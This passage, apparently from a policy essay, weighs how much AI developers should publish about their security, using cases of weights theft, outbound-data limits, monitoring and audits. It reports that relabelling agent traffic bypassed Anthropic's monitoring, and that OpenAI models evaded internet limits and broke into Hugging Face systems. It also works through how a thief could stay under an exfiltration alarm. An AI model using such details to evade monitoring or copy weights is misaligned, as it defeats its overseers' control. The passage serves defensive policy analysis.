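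Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach the fourth level in two to three years with private investment. The fifth, meant to stop the most capable states, would take at least five years. Until then, a determined state could probably break in whether or not a developer had published a paper on its security, so withholding the paper gives limited protection against such a state.

Public scrutiny does little against such attackers either. A professor can find a mistake in a diagram but cannot imitate an intelligence service that recruits employees and plants hardware. Gekker and colleagues say no commercial red team can fully do so, and they therefore want government teams to test developers using real intelligence about attackers. As the paper discloses, several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and would gain from more of it. But this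 recommendation would give work to governments, and its reasoning is sound.

Less capable intruders also remain a problem. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorized users used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release.

### Defenses that are still changing

Google had been working on BeyondCorp for about four years when it published the first paper, and Apple described features that were already in customers' phones. Anthropic, by contrast, called its limits on outbound data preliminary when it announced them. A new defense is likely to contain more mistakes, so corrections from readers could improve it more, but an attacker who read about it first could also do more damage.

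In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judged that findings about a model go out of date quickly, while logging and access controls change more slowly and lines of responsibility more slowly still. A developer could therefore publish who must approve access to model weights and expect that information to stay useful for some time. A description of its current monitoring software would soon be out of date, which would mislead other defenders but also make the description useless to attackers.

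Hall, Mundahl and Park draw a broader lesson from computer security, where engineers learned to test designs for longer after rushed ones failed badly. Competition makes that example hard for AI developers to follow, and if they wait until a design stops changing, they may never publish it.

### Reading a design without being able to test it

Matthew Green noticed a weakness in Apple's description of iMessage, and his team could then test it on real phones. Nobody outside an AI company can do the same with its internal network. If a reader says a design looks weak, the company can answer that the real system has other safeguards, and the reader can't check.

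The best evidence of how much this matters comes from a review at Anthropic in March 2026. A staff member of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks there trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the visit uncovered several previously unknown flaws. The monitoring covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic and bypassed the monitoring entirely. METR thought some of the flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

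A published outline of the monitoring would probably not have revealed the label. An outline detailed enough to reveal it would have shown attackers how to avoid the monitoring before Anthropic could fix it. METR's review concerned AI agents, not the theft of weights, but both kinds of defense depend on such internal details.

The iPhone is a poor precedent for the scrutiny an AI developer can expect from publishing a paper, and BeyondCorp is a better one. Google's papers influenced a government standard, but outsiders found flaws in its systems by testing them, not by reading the papers. A developer could come closer to the scrutiny the iPhone receives by letting customers' devices verify the software on its servers, as Apple does with Private Cloud Compute. Gekker and colleagues note that hardware for this exists but that the industry lacks a common way to check it across different chips.

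### AI as a reader of security documents

AI has made secrecy less useful for systems that outsiders can reach through the internet, as Shivram's search of Google's interfaces showed. AI tools could also combine a security paper with job advertisements, suppliers' announcements and conference talks to suggest where to attack. The paper is most useful for this when it covers systems that an AI cannot probe from outside. On balance, this favors openness about a developer's public-facing systems and more caution about its internal ones.

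AI developers also have to consider AI models as possible readers, which the four companies did not have in mind. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developer did not intend, could use published details to evade safeguards. OpenAI's models already evaded safeguards during an internal test in 2026, when they got around limits on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

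Keeping a document off the internet only partly protects it. AI developers use their models to write and maintain their own software, so a model may be able to read the internal version. Restricting what each model can open would do more to protect the document than withholding it from the public.

### Disclosure short of full publication

The argument for secrecy in 2025 and 2026 has mostly been for withholding particular details. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues think a developer can safely explain how it trains a model to behave, but could expose weaknesses by naming its monitoring tools and describing how it tests them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. Anthropic said it left out proprietary material, unfinished analysis and "information that could enable threat actors", though only the last of these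 is strictly about security. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that developers may hide training data to avoid copyright claims.

The most cautious way to publish is to state only principles. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends strong identity checks, hardened systems and encrypted processing, and describes a team that monitors who has access to which parts of a model's infrastructure. This gives attackers very little useful information, but outsiders cannot judge whether the protection is adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0 percent for its security thresholds because they were not quantitative. The developer had promised to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state actors, a standard that is nearly impossible to test.

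A developer can instead delay publication until a design is mature. Google described the openings in its new network only after closing them. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues favor short delays for some commercially sensitive information, with auditors and regulators receiving it first. In the meantime, however, other developers may repeat a mistake, and outsiders cannot correct the design while it is still easy to change. A delay also needs an end date, because a developer can always claim that the next version will be more mature.

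In a confidential review, a company shows more detail than it would publish, but to fewer people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed the company to giving outside evaluators desks, company laptops and continuing access. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also promised employee-like access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want such reviews to begin with internal AI agents and later cover how model weights are protected. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that publication alone cannot establish trust, because many security details are "legitimately confidential" and need an expert to interpret them.

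The public then has to trust the reviewers, whom the developer may have chosen and may be paying. Reviewers may also get too little access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they had six days and could neither question the model involved nor directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the lowest to be the best that current practice achieves. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. Confidential review also excludes volunteers whom nobody thought to invite, such as Green when he read Apple's guide.

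Developers can also share designs and incidents with one another. Gekker and colleagues propose a dedicated center like those in finance and energy, because a flaw that one developer finds may remain unknown to the rest until it recurs. An existing industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, already does some of this, but not every developer takes part. Sharing can be fast and detailed, which suits defenses that change every few months, but it gives the public no way to hold the members to account and may raise problems under competition law. The center would also attract attackers, because one break-in could expose the weaknesses of several companies.

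Lastly, an auditor can publish a summary of a confidential review. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and a shorter or redacted version to the public. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every three months. Under their proposal, the developer could remove sensitive material, but the evaluator would control the rest and state whether the omissions affected the conclusions.

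Readers of an audit summary learn what an independent expert concluded, but they cannot repeat the work or copy the design. The conclusion may also be out of date within weeks. Even so, publishing a summary with an outline of the design seems best for most internal defenses, because other firms can learn from the outline and the auditor can check the parts it leaves out.

### Which details of a data limit to publish

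Anthropic's limit on outbound data is a useful test because a developer could publish that the limit exists, how high it is and how much traffic sets off an alarm. Whether it should publish is a different decision for each. The figures here assume the same trillion-weight model as before, which a thief has compressed to half a terabyte.

A developer should publish that it limits outbound data and why, since the limit slows even a thief who knows about it. Other developers can then adopt the idea. Anthropic says its own limits had a further benefit, because setting them forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions. But a developer should wait to publish until the limit covers every route out, because an earlier announcement would encourage thieves to look for the routes it missed.

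Whether to publish the size of the limit is a closer call. Knowing it would let a thief plan the operation without test transfers that might expose him. But the public learns nothing from an adjective such as "strict", and Gekker and colleagues rightly want security standards to use measurable properties. Even a figure in megabits a second is not very informative unless readers also know how large the model is.

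A better figure to publish is a minimum copying time, such as "at least three days, even for a compressed copy". For the model in this example, that implies a maximum of about 15 megabits a second for the thief:

4 × 10¹² bits / 259,200 seconds ≈ 15 million bits per second

The real limit could be lower, and the developer could change it without breaking its promise. An auditor should see the exact setting and confirm the minimum. If a developer cannot promise even a few hours, publishing the figure would help a thief, but the auditor and the regulator need to know it.

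The developer should keep the alarm threshold secret (for example, 2 megabits a second of unexplained traffic when the limit is 10).

| What the thief knows | Speed he chooses | Time to copy the weights | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit but not that there is an alarm | 10 megabits a second | 4.6 days | Sounds |
| The exact threshold | 1.9 megabits a second | 24 days | Silent |
| That an alarm exists, but not its threshold | 0.2 megabits a second, to be safe | 231 days | Silent |

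In this example, hiding the threshold makes a careful thief take almost seven months longer, during which staff may find him by other means or replace the model. Hall, Mundahl and Park observe that people exploit a measure once they know that decisions depend on it. An alarm threshold seems a fairly close parallel, although they see no good one in security research. The threshold is also a good secret by Kerckhoffs's standard, because the developer can change it in minutes if it leaks. But the developer must not depend on its secrecy, since an employee might know the number.

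Reviewers should still see the threshold and test it, for instance by sending out a dummy file at several speeds. Gomez and colleagues note that access to such technical information makes an audit more reliable but increases the risk of a leak, so the reviewers should work on the developer's premises and leave the records there. Their public summary can report whether the alarm worked and whether the developer has fixed any failures, without giving the speeds.
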